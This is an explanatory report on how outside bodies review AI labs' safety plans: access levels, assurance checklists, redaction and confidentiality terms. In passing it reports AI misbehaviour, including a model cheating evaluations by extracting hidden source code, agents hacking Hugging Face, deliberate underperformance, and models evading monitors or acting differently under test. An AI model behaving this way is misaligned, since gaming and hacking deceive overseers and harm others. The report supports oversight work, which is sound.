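# Outside Experts and AI Lab Safety Plans: Confidential Review by Independent Organisations, Universities and AI Security Institutes

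## What a lab's safety plan contains and why outsiders are asked to check it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known in the field as labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety plan is any document in which a lab sets out how it will find and reduce severe risks from its AI, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Labs publish many of these plans but keep much of the evidence behind them secret, so a reader who wants to know whether a plan is sound must trust the lab on many points or rely on someone who has seen more. Independent organisations, university researchers and AI security institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks) can review more of that evidence under confidentiality agreements.

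### Frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

A safety framework is a lab's standing policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the lab promises. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve describe safeguards for released models, nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development.

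Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns possible sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. Anthropic will treat the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what it costs to employ them. It will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches, or looks set to reach, double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

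Here, "doubling" the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If the computing power a lab uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple in a normal year, its effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling how much each researcher gets done would not necessarily achieve this, because progress may not rise in proportion to the work put in.

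Anyone can read that definition and compare it with earlier versions, but applying it takes figures on unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and then a judgement about cause. Outsiders face the same problem with OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which calls for them during development as well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The public could look up what the conclusion required of OpenAI but could not see the tests.

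A risk report is a lab's periodic written argument about how much risk its current models and practices pose. Anthropic (2025) piloted the format with a report on the chance of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4, and now publishes a general one every three to six months. Each report is meant to cover the dangers considered, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place, the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic removes some passages from every report before publication, and one appendix in the February 2026 report contains only a notice that it was redacted.

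The August 2026 report shows what redaction can hide. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR had also read, the company put its central estimate of the speed-up just under a factor of two, thought that figure more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. The public sentence was not false, but the research threshold depends on whether the pace has doubled, and readers of the public text could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to that point.

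A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) that is close to a safety case and makes eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm. It also argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that is pervasive, and that any it has missed that is confined to certain contexts would do little expected harm. Two more claims concern how likely safeguards are to catch misalignment that was missed. The last two are that the company has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

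Anthropic bases its conclusion of "very unlikely" on four claims, each of which it judges sufficient to support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion therefore depends on combining the four, which helps only to the extent that they could fail independently. If the good record of earlier models and the good results of the current one both came from the same sort of test, a flaw in that test would weaken both claims. Another claim concerns the particular training processes Anthropic used, and training methods are among the first things it redacts. An outsider can therefore follow the argument and still be unable to tell whether that claim is true.

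### The case for review and the case for secrecy

External review is an outsider's judgement of a lab's own argument and evidence. The most obvious reason for it is a conflict of interest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide both whether a risk report is adequate and what follows for releasing models. Commercial pressure can also affect the policy itself. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from broader recommendations it would not commit to following alone. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on,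 the least careful would set the pace.

That argument may well be right, but a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to find it persuasive, so someone without that incentive is better placed to judge it. Seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk. They complained of moving goalposts across the industry and gave no company more than a B- for its safety framework.

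Confirmation bias can affect people who are acting in good faith. Those who expect a model to be safe tend to read ambiguous evidence that way, and colleagues who share the expectation may not notice. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but Anthropic's own readers had not caught it.

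Labs also lack some of the expertise that their plans call for. The threats span fields from virology to international security, and tests can mislead, such as when a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore wants reviewers who know how such tests go wrong. It also worries that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. The August report already includes a review of its misalignment argument by Claude, the company's own model. Outside reviewers offer some protection against manipulation, but less if they rely on the same model to do their reading.

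Public trust is another reason for outside review. Anthropic wants reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and with its own staff, and even friendly readers see why it needs them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had disclosed in August and called the report a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't verify that assumption from the public version.

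Labs have real reasons for secrecy, too. A full account of how a model might help with a biological weapon, or of which requests a safety filter misses, would help the people the plan is meant to stop. Details of security controls would help thieves who want a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. For that reason, Anthropic (2026) described its planned controls only in general terms in October 2024. Labs also withhold material to meet legal obligations and to protect individuals' privacy.

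Redactions made for competitive reasons are hard to judge. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone worried about a race between labs might accept that as a safety reason, but a firm protecting a commercial lead would write the same thing, and readers can't tell from the redactions which motive was behind them.

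Confidential review is a way around this. The reviewer reads the private text and, without disclosing it, tells the public whether the argument is sound and the redactions were reasonable. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers for both judgements, including whether anything redacted is relevant to their disagreements with the company. But Anthropic commits to a full review only when a report covers models past the research threshold and omits so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge it. The company decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, and its officers or governing bodies decide whether the omissions are that serious. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request a review at any time.

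### Testing, reviewing, auditing, investigating

Discussions of outside scrutiny often use the word "audit" for several different activities. The Next Web, for example, called the review that the Trust may request an "outside audit" in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The differences matter because a lab can submit to one kind of scrutiny and get credit for another.

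Testing a model means setting it tasks and measuring what it does. The results may support or undermine a lab's safety plan, but the tester doesn't need to have read the plan. A reviewer starts from the lab's argument and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Testing and review can give different results. METR agreed with Anthropic's February finding that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it.

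An audit is a check against a stated standard by a body independent of the company. Anthropic has committed to commissioning such a check about once a year, limited to whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. An auditor might find lapses like those Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic found these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. Because this kind of audit doesn't assess how strong the policy is, a lab could pass every year with a weak policy or fail under a demanding one for missing a deadline.

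An investigation begins with an event, and the episode in The Next Web's headline could prompt one. An investigator would want to know who switched off the filters, whether anyone had approved it, what passed through while they were off and how the company found out. Finding out would require logs and interviews with staff, and a reviewer of a finished report may not get either.

### The situation in 2023 and 2024

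Almost none of this outside work existed when labs began publishing frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, and seems to have had no special access for some time afterwards. By early 2024, according to the public record, Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute minimal access to a model before release. The company also let paid outside groups query a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the option of turning off its safety filters. Other labs mostly relied on red-teaming, in which invited experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These experts often spent around ten hours each, whereas a dedicated evaluation team might spend thousands of hours building its tests.

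Many people believed that METR was overseeing the labs. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by the end of May 2024, said that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. METR had done all the work under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and the labs had made no formal commitment to let the findings influence a release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen tasks, which can reveal hidden abilities) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

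People disagreed about the cause. One view within Anthropic was that no third party could yet do a strong audit. METR staff admitted that they had too few people to serve every leading lab at short notice, but thought the labs' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. They pointed to simpler help that labs could have accepted at once, such as comments on a draft policy or an observer inside the company. If they were right, having more evaluators would not have changed much on its own.

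By late 2026, METR had published reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had also spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. Auditing had progressed less, and in July the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading labs' updated frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

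## What reviewers need to see: model access, information and time

Labs have given outsiders more access since METR's limited tests of GPT-4 in 2023, but unevenly. A statement that experts "had access" before a release can mean a few days of sending prompts to a model or two months with internal documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a vocabulary for distinguishing these arrangements. It covers testing for dangerous abilities, but most of the scheme also suits reviewers of safety plans, who must judge the tests and safeguards a lab cites.

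### Three kinds of access

The scheme separates access to the model, information about it and time to work, since a lab can give reviewers plenty of one and little of another.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its responses. The lab may add snapshots from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, the option to turn off safety filters, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and alter the model's internal states, fine-tune it towards any objective and examine the safety filters directly.

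Deeper kinds of access matter partly for statistical reasons. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning the model also gives a better idea of the worst case.

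Stephen Casper, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had already argued with other colleagues in 2024 that black-box testing was insufficient for rigorous audits, partly because prompting is an unreliable way to find backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour). As of January 2026, however, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence for the value of these methods came from models whose weights anyone can download.

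Charnock and colleagues divide information into four types: training data, how the lab deploys the model, its internal evaluations and its safeguards. A lab can disclose a little or a lot of each. For internal evaluations, it might only assert that it ran certain tests and found no conflicting results. It might also describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. A reviewer will often want the transcripts most, because they can show whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model or a poor test.

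The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but can rarely design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

The paper combines the three kinds of access into levels:

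| Level | Model access | Information and time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | Outline of the training data, deployment and internal tests; design and performance of safeguards; at least 20 business days | No obvious dangerous ability or weakness turned up |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, probabilities and the filters' responses | Also detailed methods for internal tests and the settings used to run the model; at least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how safeguards hold up under targeted testing |
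| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and transcripts, the make-up of the training data, filter thresholds and staff access rules; more than 20 business days | The best available estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities, and whether the lab reported its own results correctly |

Charnock and colleagues think the levels match three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU code. They suggest the first for minor updates, the second for marked jumps in ability, and the third for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. Even AL1, the lowest level, includes 20 business days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less time than that.

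More of one kind of access can partly offset a shortage of another. When time is short, for example, reviewers who can see the model's output probabilities get more reliable results from fewer samples. But a reviewer who can only send prompts may miss a backdoor even with the whole training dataset, and a long set of internal reports is of little use to a reviewer with three days to read it.

### Records, people and notice

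An AL3 evaluator would know a great deal about one model, but a safety plan also makes promises about the organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A lab runs many models at once, so its public model may be well controlled while an internal one with wider permissions poses more danger. If the lab relaxes a filter or adds a tool, last month's test can be out of date. A lab might also guard its public product well but its research systems badly, so a thief could steal the weights and run them without the product's safeguards.

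Model access alone may not be enough for reviewers to reach a conclusion. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

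In June 2025, METR published its views on what else labs should share. Its current guide, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has three main topics. The first is what incidents inside the lab reveal about its models, and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. The second is whether the lab's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could get away with serious harm. The third is how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities within the lab. Reviewers can't study any of these through a model's public interface.

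Reviewers can start with internal documents. They can read the lab's argument in an unredacted safety case, then use release checklists, decision logs and meeting notes to check whether staff followed the procedures that argument relies on. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to know who wrote each document and what incentives the writers had, since this affects how far the document can be trusted. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody mentioned.

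Reviewers need training details to interpret other evidence. If a lab penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned cheating, a clean chain of thought might mean that the model had stopped cheating or only that it had stopped mentioning it. Reviewers need incident records for the same reason. A lab that reports finding nothing concerning may have searched thoroughly or barely searched, so METR has recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

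Staff can explain how decisions get made in practice, which a policy document may not show. METR wants more than this when investigating AI misbehaviour. After a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, The Decoder reported that METR was asking for complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

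Reviewers also need advance notice, which is easy to overlook. A reviewer who learns of a model when it is nearly ready for release can only use existing methods, and may not have the right specialists free. Early notice has a drawback too, because the model may change so much in the last few weeks that the reviewer studies a version the lab never releases. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and return when there is a new training run, a release or an incident. This only works if the lab tells auditors about such events or they can detect them themselves.

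### The assurance checklist

Some of the facts a reviewer needs are not in any one document. For example, it would be hard to find a record proving that a lab has never trained a model to hide an ability. METR handles this with an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that its reasoning relies on. The lab confirms or denies them in writing, with a short explanation. METR first used one in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

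The checklist that Anthropic completed soon afterwards appears in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Several of its ten assumptions concern hidden ability. The lab must say whether it has trained the model in a way that would quietly lower performance in the areas the lab's safety framework covers. It must also say whether anyone has seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and whether the lab ran monitoring that should have detected this.

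Other assumptions concern the chain of thought, on which METR relies heavily. The lab confirms or denies that METR can see the raw text, that the lab did not train the reasoning to win human approval, and that it did not penalise reasoning about deception or other misaligned behaviour. It also has to say whether the model does an unusual amount of computation between visible pieces of text, where no reader could follow it. The remaining assumptions are that METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the lab, and that the lab has not withheld a special tool or other essential information.

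A lab's written answer to a reviewer's question is not proof, but it gives reviewers more evidence than a report that omits the subject. If a risk report does not mention a problem, readers can't tell whether the lab looked for it. A direct question gives someone at the lab a reason to check. The answer is also specific enough for a colleague to recognise if it is false, and METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the responses partly for this reason. In the Anthropic review, METR's follow-up to one answer led the company to find that it may have been wrong to call training pressure on the chain of thought negligible.

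A weakness of the method is that much of the checklist is about what the lab knows, and a company that never investigated can honestly say it knows of no reason to distrust its test results. The question about deliberate underperformance is better than most because it covers the lab's monitoring as well as what it found. The public also has to rely on METR's account of Anthropic's answers, since METR was unable to publish them.

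Reviewers can test a company's written answers by interviewing its employees. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen the answers, because someone who has read them may simply repeat them. If the two accounts differ, the company may have misrepresented something, or the person who filled in the checklist may not have known what a colleague knew. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. Access to the other employees is important because volunteers may be unusually happy or unhappy with the company. METR had done only one interview when it published, so this was more a trial of the method than a real check.

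Showing the answers to all staff lets anyone object, but makes it harder to interview people who have not seen them. Holding the interviews first would solve this but cause some delay.

### One claim at three depths

Suppose a lab's safety plan considers whether an AI agent working inside the company could sabotage its research, and concludes that "our monitoring would catch this". A reviewer's ability to assess that claim depends on what the lab lets them see.

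With only the public text, reviewers can check whether the claim is clear, for example about which agents the monitoring covers and whether "catch" means before the damage or a month later. They can also work out how much of the plan would fail if the claim were false, but they are unlikely to learn whether it is true. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies describe their safeguards in general terms but do not share details such as tests of how well they work. Reviewers can therefore conclude, at most, that the argument holds if the monitoring is as good as the lab believes.

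Access to the model also lets reviewers study how hard the agent would be to catch. They can give it tasks with opportunities for sabotage and see whether it has the skill to succeed and whether its chain of thought reveals the attempt. They can also build their own monitor. A good result would support the lab's claim, and if the model proved incapable of sabotage, the claim would hardly matter. But the reviewers would have tested their own monitor on their own tasks, and the model might behave differently because it recognised a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and said that testing before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and that finding out would take "deep access to internal systems".

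With internal records, reviewers can quantify the claim. For example, the records might show that monitors read 90% of the agents' work and flag 80% of the sabotage in what they read, and that staff recognise 90% of those flags as genuine. The chance of catching a given attempt would then be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, assuming sabotage is no more common in the unread work. The lab would miss about one attempt in three, even though each separate rate is at least 80%.

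The 80% would be the hardest figure to establish, because real sabotage is presumably rare. METR suggested that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents people had found by other means. But artificial cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and the incidents people notice are probably the obvious ones. METR also considered testing the monitors on its own collection of AI misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after Anthropic's researchers helped it see that the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. An outsider who had not spoken to those researchers might have run the test and drawn the wrong conclusion.

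Incident records can be ambiguous as well. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving in fairly overt ways, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It added that a sharp fall in such incidents in later models could be a bad sign, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer can therefore use good records to judge how well the monitoring catches known kinds of misbehaviour, but the records are weaker evidence about a model that is trying to hide. Testing the live system gives better evidence. In two exercises that METR reported in March and October 2026, its staff spent three weeks on the internal monitoring at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities both times.

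### Leaks, staff time and how much is enough

Labs have already accepted that some outsiders should see more than the public, but how much more is disputed. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details they could not publish. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives assessors information and models intended to be public or ready for release. It said it also provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models or non-public information, when an evaluation needs it, under strict security measures.

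The most serious objection to giving outside reviewers access is the risk of leaks. An evaluator's notes on the gaps in a safety filter would help anyone trying to get past it. Someone who reviews several labs may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Reviewers take precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to each unreleased model by a codename, and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see that model's output (METR, 2026). It also warns staff about revealing calendar entries on meeting-room displays.

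Even so, thieves used a stolen METR access key for three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the thieves had reached sensitive information. In May 2026 other attackers began a sustained campaign against METR and probed its systems for internal data, apparently without success. METR (2026) responded to the theft by tightening its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems and increasing its monitoring. These incidents show that a reviewer who holds secrets becomes a target, though they don't show that reviewers are less secure than labs.

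The best way to protect a lab's secrets may be for reviewers to hold fewer of them. They can read the most sensitive papers in a room at the lab or on a monitored company device, and they can study a model through an interface that leaves the weights on the lab's servers. Companies considering a merger do something similar with "clean teams", small groups who see a rival's confidential data but take no part in commercial decisions. A lab that monitors a reviewer's device, however, may be able to see which records interest them, and Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, could keep each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them, but by January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

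Access can also come in stages. In the 2025 review, Anthropic first shared its draft with a small team at METR and later let the team discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff. A reviewer could start with summaries and ask for the underlying records only where a conclusion depends on them. This limits what can leak and saves the lab time.

Staff time is a constraint, because someone has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release, when the people who know the answers are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to reduce negotiation, and a single member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. They argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. That seems right for model access, where labs have at times provided most of what AL2 requires. It is less obvious for incident records and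 interviews, which labs cannot provide through an interface and which take up particular people's time.

The access a reviewer needs depends largely on whether they are looking for mistakes or for deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance on this basis. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and mostly take the company's word. They might find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but not a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and can detect carelessness or a favourable choice of test results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The upper two levels are meant to detect deliberate concealment, and Brundage and colleagues judge neither feasible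 yet. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000–600,000 for an audit at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top.

The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in what it recommends. Its distinction between error and deception is useful regardless. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research in 2026 came close to the second level in length and use of interviews, but it covered one subject rather than the whole company.

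Setting access claim by claim probably makes more sense than choosing one level for a whole plan. White-box access would help a great deal in checking a claim that a model has no hidden abilities. It would help much less in checking a claim that staff respond to alerts within an hour, for which a sample of the logs would be enough. Labs will still refuse some requests, and some refusals will be justified. When a refusal isn't justified, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The lab could still withhold the information, but it could not expect the reviewer to vouch for the claim that depended on it.

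## Confidentiality agreements, clause by clause

A contract, such as a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), usually limits how reviewers may use and share the confidential evidence a lab shows them. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025 under a mutual NDA, which required each side to keep the other's secrets. Reviewers' secrets can include unpublished test questions, which lose much of their value if a lab trains a model on them.

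Most of what the public knows about these agreements comes from reviewers' descriptions of them. METR has described its terms on publication, redaction, withdrawal and payment in some detail. Outsiders mostly have to infer the rest, including exactly what counts as confidential, how long the duty of secrecy lasts, what happens after a breach, and whether a reviewer may speak out in an emergency. The best guide to those clauses is the set of proposals in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper about reviewers who work inside a lab with much of the access that staff have.

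The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its assessment of four AI companies in early 2026. A university group or small nonprofit without a lawyer would be more likely to sign the lab's draft unchanged.

### What is secret, and from whom

The definition of confidential information affects every other clause. A broad definition covers anything the lab has not published. OpenAI had a similarly broad right to redact METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.

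A narrower definition lists what the lab may protect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a list, which Charnock and colleagues broadly endorse. A lab could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

"Commercially sensitive" is still a wide category. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples, and reviewers need that information for almost any judgement about how fast AI is advancing inside a lab. A lab could also argue that an embarrassing fact is commercially sensitive because it might drive customers away. The rule against cutting unfavourable findings therefore probably protects the public more than the list does.

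An NDA also limits who may see the information. The small METR team that first read Anthropic's 2025 draft had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Without such permission, two reviewers could each have part of the evidence for a worrying finding and not realise it.

Lab employees are also bound by confidentiality obligations, so a right to interview them is of little use unless their employer releases them from those obligations. Anthropic did this when it asked METR to investigate incidents in which Claude had mistakenly been connected to the open internet during security tests. Their agreement allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR.

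Other clauses may require reviewers to leave all copies of the material on the premises and delete their notes afterwards. Deleting notes reduces the risk of a leak, but it leaves reviewers with little to support their findings if the lab later disputes them. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow as an alternative. A third party could then keep the notes in case of a dispute.

### Publication review and redaction

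Publication review is a company's right to read, and sometimes to change or block, a reviewer's text before publication. METR's 2025 NDA gave Anthropic a right of this kind. METR thought this reasonable given what it had seen, and had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks rather than approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, which is encouraging. But METR had agreed with the company that the risk was very low, so this case doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep to the understanding if the conclusions were damaging.

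METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None of the four had a right to approve the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

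Redaction can be detailed. METR's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. Readers could still follow what the agents had done and, for the most part, why.

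Feedback can change a report in less visible ways. OpenAI commented on more than confidential details, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these edits may well have improved the report. But readers, who can spot a paraphrase by its curly brackets, can't tell whether a paragraph used to be more critical.

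An agreement can let reviewers publish their conclusions while the company controls what evidence they publish, which explains some apparently conflicting news about Anthropic. In October 2026, the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research, METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk even though Anthropic had cut most of the best evidence for them. A right to publish conclusions is valuable, but if the company can withhold the evidence, the public may have to take those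 conclusions on trust.

### Disclosing the terms, leaving, paying and finishing

Readers can only interpret a reviewer's silence if they know what the reviewer was free to say. A right to disclose the terms is therefore one of the more useful clauses, and one of the easiest for a lab to grant. Without such rights, readers can mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation whose employee joined the investigation, could describe the terms of the Hugging Face work. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

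A withdrawal clause can let a company hide that it ever took part in a review. During METR's February to March 2026 pilot, any participant could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of some non-public information. Suppose ten labs join a similar exercise and three have serious problems. If those three leave, the public reads about seven fairly well-run labs and, unaware that three results are missing, may conclude that serious problems are rare.

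METR offered the silent exit partly to keep good working relationships with the companies, and fewer might have joined a first pilot without it. Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a lab could block publication of the findings but not disclosure of the review's existence, purpose and dates. Outsiders could then ask why there was no report. That seems a better default once labs are used to being assessed.

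Payment terms vary more between organisations. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it accepts free credits for running the companies' models, and used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. According to METR's *Updates*, donors had committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing the credits would probably not threaten its survival. Losing access to unreleased models would be more serious, because METR could not buy that elsewhere.

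Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. Payment alone doesn't make a reviewer unreliable; companies routinely pay their financial auditors. A fee that depended on the result would be much worse. Charnock and colleagues would rule that out, along with significant commercial ties between the evaluator and the company.

An agreement has to set an end date for the work, and an early one can benefit the lab. METR initially planned two days at OpenAI's offices for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI invited the team back twice, which brought the total to six days and gave METR a more complete set of transcripts. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the Claude incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree, so the lab could refuse an extension just as the investigators reach something awkward. Charnock and colleagues suggest that some reviews should instead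 end when the reviewers have completed an agreed set of tests or gathered enough evidence for each question.

The duty of secrecy normally outlasts the work, but its duration is one of the terms outsiders have to infer. There is a good case for permanent secrecy about a detail that would help someone make a biological weapon, but a much weaker one for a training method that every lab has abandoned within two years.

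### Exceptions for regulators and imminent danger

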